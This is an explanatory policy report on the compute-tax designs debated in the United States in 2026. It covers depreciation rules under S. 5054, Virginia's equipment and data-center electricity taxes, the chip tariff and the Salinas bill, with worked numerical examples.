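# How a tax on AI compute would be levied: the designs debated in 2026

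## What a compute tax is and how it entered the debate

A compute tax is a tax whose amount depends on the computing work behind artificial intelligence (AI). It can fall on the hardware that trains and runs AI models, on the use of that hardware, or on a stand-in for either, such as the electricity the machines draw. The idea reached a general readership in the United States in early May 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published Katie Bindley's explainer, "What Is a 'Compute Tax' and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?" According to the fullest summary of that article, PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), the Journal described two versions. In one, the companies that operate data centers (the buildings full of servers where AI models run) would pay the tax. In the other, businesses and consumers would pay according to how many tokens they use. Tokens are the small pieces of text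 or other data that AI models read and write, often words or parts of words, and developers often charge for the use of their models per million tokens.

The people Bindley interviewed wanted different things from such a tax. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, called it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation." (Michel (2026) quotes the line to attack it in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*.) Andrew Yang, the entrepreneur who ran for president in 2020, wanted the revenue. He told Bindley that the biggest AI companies pay too little tax for the wealth they generate, and that any new revenue should go directly to ordinary people; MediaPost's *Will Advertisers Pay A Tax For Using AI?* (2026) adds that he would put it toward a universal basic income. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, said that half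 a year earlier one heard of the idea "only in very select circles," but that it had become "much more mainstream in the last three months."

Korinek was reporting a trend there, not campaigning for the tax. In January 2026 he and Lee Lockwood had published a working paper at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that advises against taxing computing hardware for the time being. He holds an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no say in that work. The Journal quoted two other economists, Pascual Restrepo and Erik Brynjolfsson, who doubted that computing power is the right thing to tax.

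### From robots to computing power

The idea comes partly from the robot tax, which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates supported in an interview with the news site Quartz (Delaney 2017, *Bill Gates*). A factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year pays income tax and Social Security tax on that income. Those payments stop when a robot takes over the job, so Gates thought the government should tax the robot "at a similar level" and spend the money on work that needs people, such as care for the elderly and smaller school classes. Asked whether this would discourage innovation, Gates did not deny it. He said governments should be willing to "even slow down the speed" of adoption while they worked out which communities it hurt most and which retraining programs helped. In the same month as the interview, European Union lawmakers rejected a tax on robot owners that would have funded retraining.

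A robot tax is hard to write because nobody can say exactly what a robot is. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, recalls that tax practitioners raised this problem, and asks whether a cash machine would count. AI software that does office work makes robots even harder to define, since it can replace an employee without any machine arriving in the building. Taxing compute instead is appealing largely because much of this software runs in data centers, which are large, hard to hide and already have an electricity meter. Definition is still partly a problem, because the same kind of chip that trains a language model can also render a video game, as Albrecht points out.

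In August 2026, Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* that Gates was now calling for taxes on AI tokens as well as robots. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favored a version of a compute tax in 2021 but has since said that his thinking has changed.

The debate is rooted in a worry about jobs, for which the evidence was still mixed in 2026. Moneywise's *‘AI is going to gut white-collar employment’* cites an April estimate by Goldman Sachs that AI was reducing US payroll growth by 16,000 jobs a month, which is noticeable but far from mass unemployment. Altman said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared now looked less likely.

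### Where a government could collect

A government could collect a compute tax at any of several sales between the chip factory and the chatbot user. A manufacturer sells chips and servers to a data center operator, and a utility sells the operator electricity. The operator then rents computing time to a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If one company does both jobs, as Google does, there is no sale at this step. Finally, the developer sells the use of its model to businesses that use AI to produce something else and to final consumers.

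A hypothetical server makes the differences easier to see. It costs $400,000 and uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which cost $10,000 at 10 cents each. The data center operator rents it to a developer for $200,000 a year. The developer processes 100 billion tokens a year on it and sells them at $3 per million, earning $240,000 from businesses and $60,000 from households, or $300,000 in total. Suppose a government wants to raise $3,000 a year from this server, and the tax doesn't change anyone's behavior.

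| Point in the chain | What the tax measures | Amount in a year | Rate that brings in $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Value of the hardware | $400,000 | 0.75% |
| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours | 100,000 | 3 cents each |
| Data center | Operator's receipts | $200,000 | 1.5% |
| Model developer | Developer's revenue | $300,000 | 1% |
| Business users and consumers | Tokens | 100 billion | 3 cents per million |
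| Final consumers only | Sales to households | $60,000 | 5% |

Somebody has proposed a tax at nearly every one of these points. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports on a July 2026 bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia that targets hardware by ending bonus depreciation for data centers. Bonus depreciation lets a business deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it starts using it, so Warner's bill would make servers more expensive to own without creating a new tax. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon would tax the electricity of data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which would cost the imaginary server $1,000 a year. Virginia has a state law that applies at the same point. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed in August to tax the receipts of data center operators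 and end their bonus depreciation.

Senators Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Bernie Sanders of Vermont have plans for levies on AI companies' revenue or shares. These are compute taxes only in a loose sense, because the amount depends on what a company earns or is worth and hardly at all on how much computing it does, but Congress could adopt them instead of one. Representative Greg Casar of Texas has a bill that would tax tokens at a rate tied to the unemployment rate. Korinek and Lockwood recommend a tax on AI services that exempts sales to businesses, which is close to the design in the last row of the table.

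*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts 34 options by who pays. Many, such as a tax on layoffs or a wealth tax, have nothing to do with computing power.

### The tax terms

The base of a tax is what the tax measures. The third column of the table gives the size of each base, and the fourth shows how that size affects the rate. To raise the same amount, a tax on the $60,000 of household sales needs a rate five times as high as a tax on all $300,000 of the developer's revenue.

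Most of the designs are excise taxes, which are taxes on a particular good, service or activity, such as gasoline or cigarettes. An excise can be a fixed sum per unit, such as a kilowatt-hour or a million tokens, or a percentage of the price. The two can raise the same amount when a law passes but different amounts once prices change. Suppose a company sells 100 billion tokens at $3 per million. A tax of 3 cents per million tokens and a tax of 1% of revenue would each raise $3,000. If competition then pushed the price down to $1 per million and use stayed the same, the per-unit tax would still raise $3,000, which is now 3% of revenue, while the percentage tax would raise $1,000.

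The government also needs different records for the two kinds of tax: a meter reading for a per-unit tax on electricity, and a price for a percentage tax. A company that uses its own servers has no rental price to report, or has some freedom in choosing one.

A gross receipts tax is a percentage tax on everything a business takes in from sales, with no deduction for costs. Say the data center operator in the example spends $180,000 a year on wear to the server, power, the building, staff and interest, and keeps $20,000 of the $200,000 rent as profit. A 1.5% tax on receipts costs $3,000, or 15% of that profit. In a year with no profit, the operator still owes $3,000, whereas it would owe nothing under an ordinary corporate income tax. This appeals to people who want AI companies to start paying soon. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because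 they are not profitable.

The company that sends the tax to the government may not be the one that bears the cost. If the operator responds to the $3,000 tax by raising the developer's rent by $2,400, the developer bears 80% of the tax and the operator bears the remaining $600. Economists call this 80% pass-through. The developer may then raise the price of tokens, and a business that buys tokens may raise its own prices, so that part of the tax ends up in the price of an insurance policy or a pair of shoes. The main objection to taxing business inputs starts from this pass-through.

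### Machines owned and machines used

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) separate taxes on a stock from taxes on a flow. A stock exists at a given moment, such as the servers a company owns, while a flow happens over a period, such as the tokens those servers process in a year. If the imaginary server stands idle for half the year, a 0.75% tax on its value still costs $3,000, but the token tax drops to $1,500 and the electricity tax drops to roughly the same amount. A tax on the stock discourages buying the server, but once the server is running, an extra hour of work adds nothing to the tax. A tax on tokens makes every extra request a little more expensive.

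The term "compute tax" is used inconsistently. Korinek and Lockwood use it only for the tax on the stock, which they treat as a tax on capital. They put token taxes in a separate class and treat them as consumption taxes when final consumers pay them. Albrecht accepts the distinction but thinks a token tax that exempts businesses is just a sales tax on consumer AI services and should not be called a compute tax. The Journal used the term for both. The broad usage is more practical because the politicians who propose these taxes present them as answers to the same problem.

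The Journal's tax on data center operators would be a tax on a stock if operators paid on the value of their servers, and a tax on a flow if they paid on electricity or receipts. Albrecht judged in June 2026 that the stock version was the more common proposal, but that fits the bills of the following months less well. Salinas's bill would tax electricity, Wyden's receipts and Casar's tokens, which are all flows. Only the depreciation measures of Warner and Wyden apply directly to the machines.

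### Two aims

Supporters of a compute tax hope that it will raise revenue, slow automation, or both. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, estimate that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labor. Payroll taxes bring in roughly 36% of federal revenue and individual income taxes another 49%, most of it from wages and retirement income. If AI does work that people now do for wages, the government loses some of this revenue just as more people need help. Gates argued in 2017, and Johnson later told the Journal, that taxing the machines would slow automation and give workers and towns time to adjust.

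The bills do not always make clear which aim comes first. Wyden's white paper prioritizes aid for people whom AI harms economically, which requires revenue. Casar would put the proceeds of the token tax into a trust fund for job programs. But a co-sponsor, Representative Sara Jacobs of California, stresses that the bill taxes certain uses of AI "especially when they lead to job cuts," which sounds more like a deterrent. Salinas suggests spending the money on public lands, affordable housing and hazardous waste cleanup. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that the debate has moved to which tax to choose before lawmakers have decided what it should accomplish.

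### The position in December 2026

No federal compute tax is law. Most of the pressure for one has come from Democrats and their allies on the left. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), a survey of Congress from late June, reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts was calling for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use. It also described Casar and Wyden's work on the ideas that became their August proposals. Wyden followed on October 23 with the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), which combines payments from data centers with support for workers' wages.

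Republican senators differ on the idea. Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Roll Call that a tax would slow AI down in the United States and send it elsewhere, referring to China, while Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax AI companies "not bad." Within the industry, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January that the inequality he expects from AI would justify "a more robust tax policy." An October poll that Ramzanali cites found that 64% of voters in presidential battleground states favored new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

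Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. The 2026 bills lapse when the old Congress ends that month, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Any tax that passes would then need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Trump said in June that AI companies should "give something back to the public," which leaves open whether he would accept a tax.

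## Taxing the hardware: depreciation rules, equipment taxes and chip levies

A tax on AI compute could first be collected when a data center operator buys its chips and servers. The main proposal is S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21. It would end bonus depreciation for AI data centers, so their owners would deduct the cost of equipment over several years. Two taxes already apply to the equipment directly. Counties in Virginia tax it every year, and since January 2026 the federal government has imposed a tariff on advanced AI chips, except those that go into American data centers.

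### What an early deduction is worth

A company pays corporate income tax on its profit, which is revenue minus costs. It deducts wages and electricity bills as it pays them. A server lasts for years, so the traditional rule spreads its cost over a fixed schedule, with each year's share called depreciation. Bonus depreciation lets the company deduct some or all of that cost in the first year. A 2025 tax law made the 100% version permanent for all industries. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, expected this to reduce federal revenue by $362.7 billion over 2025–2034.

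The company deducts the same total either way, and only the timing differs. Suppose it buys $1 billion of servers and pays the 21% corporate rate. With bonus depreciation, it deducts the whole $1 billion in the first year and saves $210 million in tax. S. 5054 has no schedule of its own, so the servers would follow the ordinary five-year schedule for computers. (That schedule spans six tax years because the tax code treats equipment as if the company had bought it halfway through the first year.) The last column of the table shows what each year's saving is worth at the start to a company that could earn 8% a year on its money.

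| Year | Deduction ($ million) | Tax saved ($ million) | Value at the start ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 320.0 | 67.2 | 62.2 |
| 3 | 192.0 | 40.3 | 34.6 |
| 4 | 115.2 | 24.2 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 115.2 | 24.2 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 57.6 | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| Total | 1,000.0 | 210.0 | 184.0 |

The delay costs the company $26 million, the difference between $210 million and $184 million. That is 2.6% of the price, so losing bonus depreciation has about the same effect as a one-time 2.6% tax on buying servers. On the hypothetical $400,000 server, the loss is about $10,400. The loss also depends on the interest rate. On $1 billion of servers, it is $14 million at 4% and $36 million at 12%.

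A deduction only helps a company with taxable profit, so unprofitable developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little. The cost would fall first on profitable companies that own data centers, such as Microsoft and Amazon, which might then pass some of it on to the developers that rent from them.

### Which data centers would lose it

S. 5054 defines an AI data center as a building or group of buildings dedicated to housing computing and network equipment and to storing, processing and moving data. The equipment must include at least one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that most AI models run on, and at least 20% of the facility must be used to develop or operate AI.

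One GPU anywhere in the building is enough to meet the GPU condition. But the bill defines a GPU as a circuit designed to speed up image rendering, graphics processing and parallel computation, and some companies fill data centers with AI chips of their own design that do not render images, such as Google's tensor processing units. An operator using only these chips could argue that it has no GPUs and so does not meet the condition.

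The 20% condition is harder to apply, because the bill has no rule for measuring it. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson raise this problem in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, as does the law firm King & Spalding in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). AI servers might take up 15% of a building's floor, draw 40% of its electricity and account for 60% of its equipment cost. The building would then meet the condition by electricity or cost, but not by floor space. The choice of measure could affect a lot of money, because the condition is all or nothing. At 20%, all the equipment in the building loses bonus depreciation, including servers that only store photos, while at 19% even the AI servers keep it. An operator near the line could stay under it by moving AI work to another building, unless the tax authorities treated the whole site as a single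 group of buildings. The bill also has no rule for a building that crosses the line a year after the company has taken its deduction.

An AI data center is exempt from the rule if it has a Gold or Platinum certificate from LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings. The Secretary of Energy and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency may also accept another standard that is at least as strict. A company about to install $1 billion of servers could spend up to $26 million to earn the certificate and still come out ahead, and the certificate would save it money again each time it replaced the servers. For an operator that can reach Gold cheaply, S. 5054 works mainly as an incentive to build greener data centers rather than as a tax on computing.

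The bill also has a rule for leased data centers, which borrows from an old Treasury regulation, *26 CFR § 1.167(a)–11* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The length of a lease does not affect the depreciation schedule, so a landlord that rents out equipment for two years cannot write it off over two years. In general, the landlord must also use the schedule that would apply if the tenant owned the equipment. The regulation makes an exception for property that has its own schedule regardless of the business using it, such as trucks and railroad cars. Computers also have their own schedule, so the leasing rule would probably have little effect on servers and more on other equipment in the building.

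All of this would apply to equipment that a company starts using after the bill becomes law, including new servers in old buildings. Wyden's August white paper (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) would withdraw bonus depreciation only from new data centers.

### The disclosure duties

The second half of S. 5054 applies to data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they do any AI work. Each year, operators would have to report their monthly water and electricity use, how they generated any power on site, their greenhouse gas emissions and their backup power. Operators of new data centers would have to submit estimates 180 days before opening, and operators of existing ones would have to file their first report within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the information every year, and confidentiality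 agreements could not prevent this. An operator that failed to report would face a penalty of up to $50,000 a day if it was negligent, or $100,000 if it acted knowingly. King & Spalding points out that the bill does not name a federal agency to collect these penalties.

These reports would supply the monthly electricity figures, including power from on-site generators, needed for a tax on electricity. They would not help anyone apply the 20% condition, because operators would not have to disclose how many chips they own, what the chips cost or how much of the work is AI.

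### What the bill would raise

Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank that favors low and uniform taxes, estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. They expect revenue of $6 billion to $7 billion a year through 2030, less after that, and small losses from 2034 on.

The $1 billion purchase shows why the revenue fades. In the first year the government collects $168 million more than it would with bonus depreciation, because the company saves $42 million in tax instead of $210 million. Over the next five years the company takes the rest of its deductions, and the government gives back the whole $168 million. As long as companies buy more servers each year, the extra tax on new purchases exceeds the amount given back on old ones. Once purchases level off, the two roughly cancel out. The government mainly gains from having the money sooner.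 When Lautz and colleagues allow for a slightly smaller economy (by less than 0.05% in the long run), their estimate drops to $18.2 billion.

Their figures also depend on how many data centers the bill would reach. In the central estimate, half the data centers meet the AI condition and 10% of the otherwise qualifying ones have the environmental certificate. If 35% meet the condition and a quarter of those have the certificate, the bill raises $17.5 billion. If 70% meet it and none has the certificate, it raises about $47 billion.

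The estimates may still be too low. The central one starts from $65 billion of affected investment in 2027, which, after dividing out the percentages, implies about $144 billion of total data center equipment investment that year. Yet the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). Some of those machines went to other uses, but if most went to data centers, the implied total is well below what companies are spending.

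### Taxing the machines every year: Virginia's counties

Local governments in Virginia tax the equipment that businesses own, much as they tax buildings. Prince William County, outside Washington, had 55 completed data centers in 2025, and its *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026) explains in unusual detail how such a tax works. Every year, each business lists the equipment it had in the county on January 1, with the original cost and year of purchase. The taxable value of a computer bought the previous year is 50% of its original cost, and the share falls with age to 5% for machines five or more years old.

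The 2026 rate is $4.50 per $100 of taxable value. The owner of $1 billion of servers would therefore owe $22.5 million in the first year and $2.25 million a year once the servers reach the 5% floor. The first bill alone is close to the $26 million that the same owner would lose under S. 5054, though the owner can deduct local taxes from its federal taxable income. In 2025, all the data center equipment in the county, including furniture and fixtures, had an original cost of $21.1 billion and a taxable value of $5.9 billion. The county collected $241.4 million on it, or about 1.1% of the original cost, and $218.1 million of that was from computers.

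| Tax year | Rate on computer equipment, per $100 | Revenue from data centers' computers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.25 | 20.3 |
| 2020 | $1.35 | 24.6 |
| 2021 | $1.50 | 34.1 |
| 2022 | $1.65 | 40.4 |
| 2023 | $2.15 | 66.4 |
| 2024 | $3.70 | 123.9 |
| 2025 | $4.15 | 218.1 |

The tax rate and the taxable value of the computers both more than tripled between 2019 and 2025, so a tax of this size did not stop data centers from growing in the county. It is harder to say how many more would have come at the old rate, because the county also has good fiber connections and is close to major network hubs, and demand for AI rose everywhere in those years. Other places compete by taxing less. Ramzanali lists sales tax exemptions and property tax reductions among the public subsidies behind the AI boom.

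Prince William County taxes every business computer at the same rate, so it doesn't have to define AI. Data centers still pay nearly 99% of the tax. The drawback is that the county taxes a server used for email at the same rate as one used for a chatbot.

The schedule is a weaker point because it is based on age and ignores use and market price. Operators now keep servers for five or six years, up from three or four, according to the Prince William County figures, but they often replace AI chips sooner. A machine may therefore still be doing valuable work when the county values it at 5% of its cost. Virginia law requires counties to assess equipment at fair market value. Neighboring Loudoun County lengthened its schedule for data center computers in January 2026 to follow market values more closely, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective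 Jan. 1*.

Loudoun also depends heavily on this money. Its rate for data center equipment is $4.15, and data centers pay 45% of all its local taxes, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The county keeps a reserve in case their payments drop, and its proposed fiscal 2026 budget set aside $47.7 million for it (Blue Ridge Leader, *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*).

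### The chip tariff and its exemptions

On January 14, 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff, or import tax, on certain advanced chips under Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. According to Pixel Magazine's *Tarifa dos EUA a chips mira IA mas ainda poupa data centres* (2026), the tariff covers three customs categories of data processing machines and parts, and within them only chips above certain levels of performance and memory bandwidth. Those levels are high enough to include AI chips but exclude ordinary processors. This definition is easier to apply than the 20% condition in S. 5054, because a customs officer can check it against a specification sheet without knowing what the chip will be used for.

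The tariff's seven exemptions, though, depend on use. They cover repairs, research, startups, the public sector, consumer electronics, civilian industry and data centers in the United States. Hsiao writes that because of the data center exemption, importers paid almost no tariff on the $143.2 billion of machines that arrived in the first half of 2026.

The data center exemption may not last. The government was due to finish reviewing it by July 1 but had published nothing by late August, as Stan (2026) reported in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said he wants a broad chip tariff that spares companies committed to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In late October the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby,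 was still treating a tariff on data center hardware as a possibility. It put the cost at about $180 billion a year in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (CCIA, 2026).

The $180 billion figure looks high for the existing tariff. If imports continued at the pace of early 2026, a 25% tariff on all of them would collect about $72 billion a year. Reaching $180 billion would require a higher rate, more taxed products, rapid growth in imports or costs beyond the tariff itself. Even $72 billion is far more than S. 5054 would raise in its best year. A 25% tariff on $1 billion of imported servers costs the buyer up to $250 million, nearly ten times as much as losing bonus depreciation.

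An export fee would apply to chips leaving the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government would have to collect the fee in another form. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licenses. The January tariff may also work partly as an export fee, because it exempts so many domestic uses that many of the chips still taxed are likely to be passing through the country to buyers abroad. The weakness of an export fee as a compute tax is that it makes computing more expensive abroad but not in American data centers.

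### Should the tax code treat all investment alike?

The Tax Foundation's main objection to S. 5054 is that it singles out one kind of investment. Lautz and colleagues would let businesses deduct the cost of any investment and then tax the profits. They also warn that the bill could push investment abroad.

The argument for immediate deduction is that it doesn't discourage break-even investments, while the government still gets its share of any higher return. Suppose a company can earn 8% on its money elsewhere, and a $100 machine will bring in $108 a year from now and then wear out. Without any tax, the machine is just worth buying. If the company deducts the $100 immediately at a 21% rate, the government in effect pays $21 of the price and takes $22.68 of the income. The company puts in $79 and keeps $85.32, still an 8% return. If it has to wait a year for the deduction, it puts in $100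 and keeps $106.32. The return falls to 6.3%, so the company no longer buys the machine. S. 5054 would bring back this penalty for delayed deduction, but only for equipment in AI data centers.

The other hardware taxes are no more neutral. Prince William County's *Tax Rates* (2026) lists rates per $100 of $4.50 for computers, $2.00 for manufacturing machinery and $1.00 for research equipment. The chip tariff is designed to treat one type of processor differently from another.

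Lautz and colleagues add that existing taxes on profits, capital gains and property will probably catch the exceptional returns from AI. Recent corporate tax rates give some reason to doubt this. Ramzanali cites effective federal rates of 1.4% for Amazon, 2.4% for Microsoft and 7.9% for Alphabet, against the statutory rate of 21%. Part of the gap is probably timing, since a company that deducts the cost of its servers now cannot deduct it again later. But a company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing the tax for as long as the boom lasts.

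The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that favors higher taxes on corporations and the wealthy, thinks current tax rules already favor machines over employees. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, compare a business that pays $500,000 for a machine over ten years with one that pays an employee the same amount over the same period. The business that buys the machine can deduct the full $500,000 in the first year, while the employer deducts the wages as it pays them. At an interest rate of 8%, the early deduction is worth about $29,000 more.

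However, that advantage comes from the loan. A business that pays cash for a machine deducts the cost when it pays, just as it does with wages. The bias appears when the business deducts the whole price now, pays over ten years and also deducts the interest. If the company borrows the full price of the $100 machine at 8%, and the machine brings in $108 a year later, the company owes the bank $108 and earns nothing before tax. After tax, it gets $21 now and pays $21 a year later, which amounts to an interest-free loan from the government for a project that makes no profit. Wamhoff and colleagues want sharp limits on interest deductions, and note that many supporters of immediate deduction also see the combination as a potential tax shelter.

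ITEP's side probably has a better argument in payroll taxes, which businesses owe on wages but not on machines, than in the timing of deductions. Even if immediate deduction treats all machines alike, machines can still have a tax advantage over workers.

But this complaint applies to machines in general, and S. 5054 covers very few of them. Under Warner's bill, a warehouse robot that replaced ten workers would keep its bonus depreciation, and so would a chatbot's servers in a building with a LEED Gold certificate. Wamhoff and colleagues discuss broader changes, such as ending immediate deduction for all companies or making every business deduct the cost of equipment gradually as it wears out.

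## Taxing data center electricity: Virginia's law and the federal proposals

Since July 1, 2026, Virginia has taxed data centers 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) describes this as the first statewide tax in the country tied specifically to data center electricity. Representative Salinas and Senator Warren want a similar tax nationwide.

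### How Virginia's tax works

The tax came out of a fight among Democrats over the state budget. The Virginia Senate wanted to end the sales tax exemption for data center equipment, and Governor Abigail Spanberger and the Democrats in the House of Delegates wanted to keep it. The dispute threatened to cause the state's first government shutdown, according to *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026). On June 19 the leaders of the two chambers agreed to keep the exemption and to tax electricity instead, for two years.

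The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) applies to facilities that mainly store, manage and process digital data and have equipment to handle at least 1 megawatt of power and cooling. Facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services are exempt. A facility that draws 1 megawatt around the clock uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours a year and owes about $96,000.

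The State Corporation Commission, which regulates Virginia's utilities, collects the tax every month, and the electricity supplier shows it as a separate line on the data center's bill. Often several companies rent space for their servers in a data center that another company owns. In that case, whoever holds the utility account owes the tax. Donnellan (2026) points out in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs* that a landlord that wants its tenants to pay may have to check its contracts and the separate meters in the building.

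Operators that generate their own power owe the same 1.1 cents, so they can't lower their tax by putting gas turbines next to the building or solar panels on the roof. They send the money to the commission each month and report their usage every quarter to the state's environmental agency, which checks the figures with the commission.

### The $600 million cap

Virginia can keep no more than $600 million of the tax for its general fund in any fiscal year (July to June). The tax raises that much when data centers use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, an average of 6.2 gigawatts. The state refunds anything above the cap, minus the commission's costs, to the operators the following year, without interest and in proportion to what each paid.

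If the state's data centers used 60 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, they would pay $660 million and later get $60 million back, for an average rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour after refunds. If they used 109 billion kilowatt-hours, the average rate would be 0.55 cents. Above the cap, operators share a fixed bill of $600 million, so the average rate falls as the industry uses more electricity.

A single operator still saves money by using less, but a large one saves less per kilowatt-hour than a small one. When total use is 60 billion kilowatt-hours, a small operator saves about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour cut. A company that uses a quarter of the total saves only 0.75 cents, because its cut raises the average rate on the power it still uses.

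The cap also affects the state's own incentives. By October, Democrats were linking the new revenue to lower health insurance rates for 200,000 Virginians. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warned that this could give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centers built. That risk is real while collections are below the $600 million cap, but above it, another data center adds nothing to this part of the budget.

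### The first collections

On October 20, the State Corporation Commission told the Senate's budget committee that it had collected about $26 million from the tax for July and August, compared with the roughly $100 million expected (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (Kutner, 2026) reports that officials were still "optimistic" about reaching $600 million for the year.

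The state took in much more in October, $66.5 million, which brought the total to $91.4 million, according to Schmidt (2026), in *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*. It still projects $600 million by June 30. To reach that, it needs an average of $63.6 million in each of the remaining eight months, nearly as much as it took in during October.

October may not have been a normal month. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, October's $66.5 million is the tax on about 6 billion kilowatt-hours. If all of that was September's power, Virginia's data centers were drawing 8.4 gigawatts on average, a third more than the forecast requires. More likely, some of the money was late payment for July and August. But spreading the whole $91.4 million over July, August and September gives an average of only 3.8 gigawatts, well short of the forecast.

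An older estimate falls between the two. According to News From The States, legislative auditors used utility forecasts from the previous year to put the load of Virginia's data centers at about 5,050 megawatts in 2024. Running constantly, that load would produce $487 million a year. The $600 million figure therefore depends on growth since then, which is plausible given the amount of construction, but collections through October don't yet confirm it.

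### Why Virginia kept the equipment exemption

The exemption lets qualifying operators and their tenants buy computers and software without paying sales tax. Spanberger and the House Democrats argued that repealing it would amount to breaking a contract with companies that had already invested and could hurt the state's business climate. The budget deal leaves it in place through 2035. According to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers*, this is essentially what industry lobbyists had asked for.

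They had a financial reason to prefer the electricity tax. Operators reported saving about $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025 on $33.2 billion of purchases, more than three times the most that Virginia can keep from the new tax in a year. Donnellan cautions against comparing the two amounts too directly, because the $1.94 billion includes local taxes, nobody has verified it independently, and it varies with the amount of construction.

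Comparing the two measures for a single server avoids some of these problems. The hypothetical $400,000 server uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and the exemption saves its buyer about $23,000 at the rate those totals imply. The electricity tax costs $1,100 a year, so the server would have to run for about 21 years before the tax cancelled out the exemption. Operators replace servers long before that, and the replacements are exempt too. Together, the two measures still favor data centers, because Virginia gives up much more tax on the purchase of AI hardware than it collects on the electricity used to run it.

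According to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026), state auditors estimate that the exemption saved companies an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 through 2025, and that the business it attracted generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents per dollar. The difference of $632.1 million is close to what the new tax should bring in, though the exemption has grown since fiscal 2021. The auditors left out local taxes, such as Prince William County's tax on equipment, which matter a good deal in judging whether the exemption pays for itself.

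### The Salinas bill

Salinas's House bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (H.R. 10102), would impose a federal tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. It would apply to facilities that mainly contain equipment to process, store or transmit digital information and have a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt. The tax would have no cap, refund or end date. Virginia's data centers would owe both the federal and state taxes, a total of 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour.

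The bill is only a few pages long, and much of it concerns how to spend the money. It taxes "each data center" without saying who owes the tax, so the Treasury would have to choose between the landlord, the tenant and the holder of the utility account. Unlike Virginia's law, the bill doesn't exempt communications companies, and its definition of a data center includes equipment that transmits information, so a large telephone exchange might have to pay. The bill also doesn't define a "facility." An operator just above 1 megawatt could save close to $90,000 a year by getting below that threshold, or by persuading the Treasury that its site is two facilities.

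H.R. 10102 is projected to raise $1.76 billion a year, which at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour means taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated that US data centers used the same amount in 2023. The International Energy Agency estimated about 183 billion for 2024, and the laboratory expected 325 to 580 billion by 2028.

| Estimate of US data center use | Kilowatt-hours (billion) | Revenue at 1 cent ($ billion) |
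|---|---|---|
| 2023, Lawrence Berkeley | 176 | 1.76 |
| 2024, International Energy Agency | 183 | 1.83 |
| 2028, Lawrence Berkeley, low | 325 | 3.25 |
| 2028, Lawrence Berkeley, high | 580 | 5.80 |

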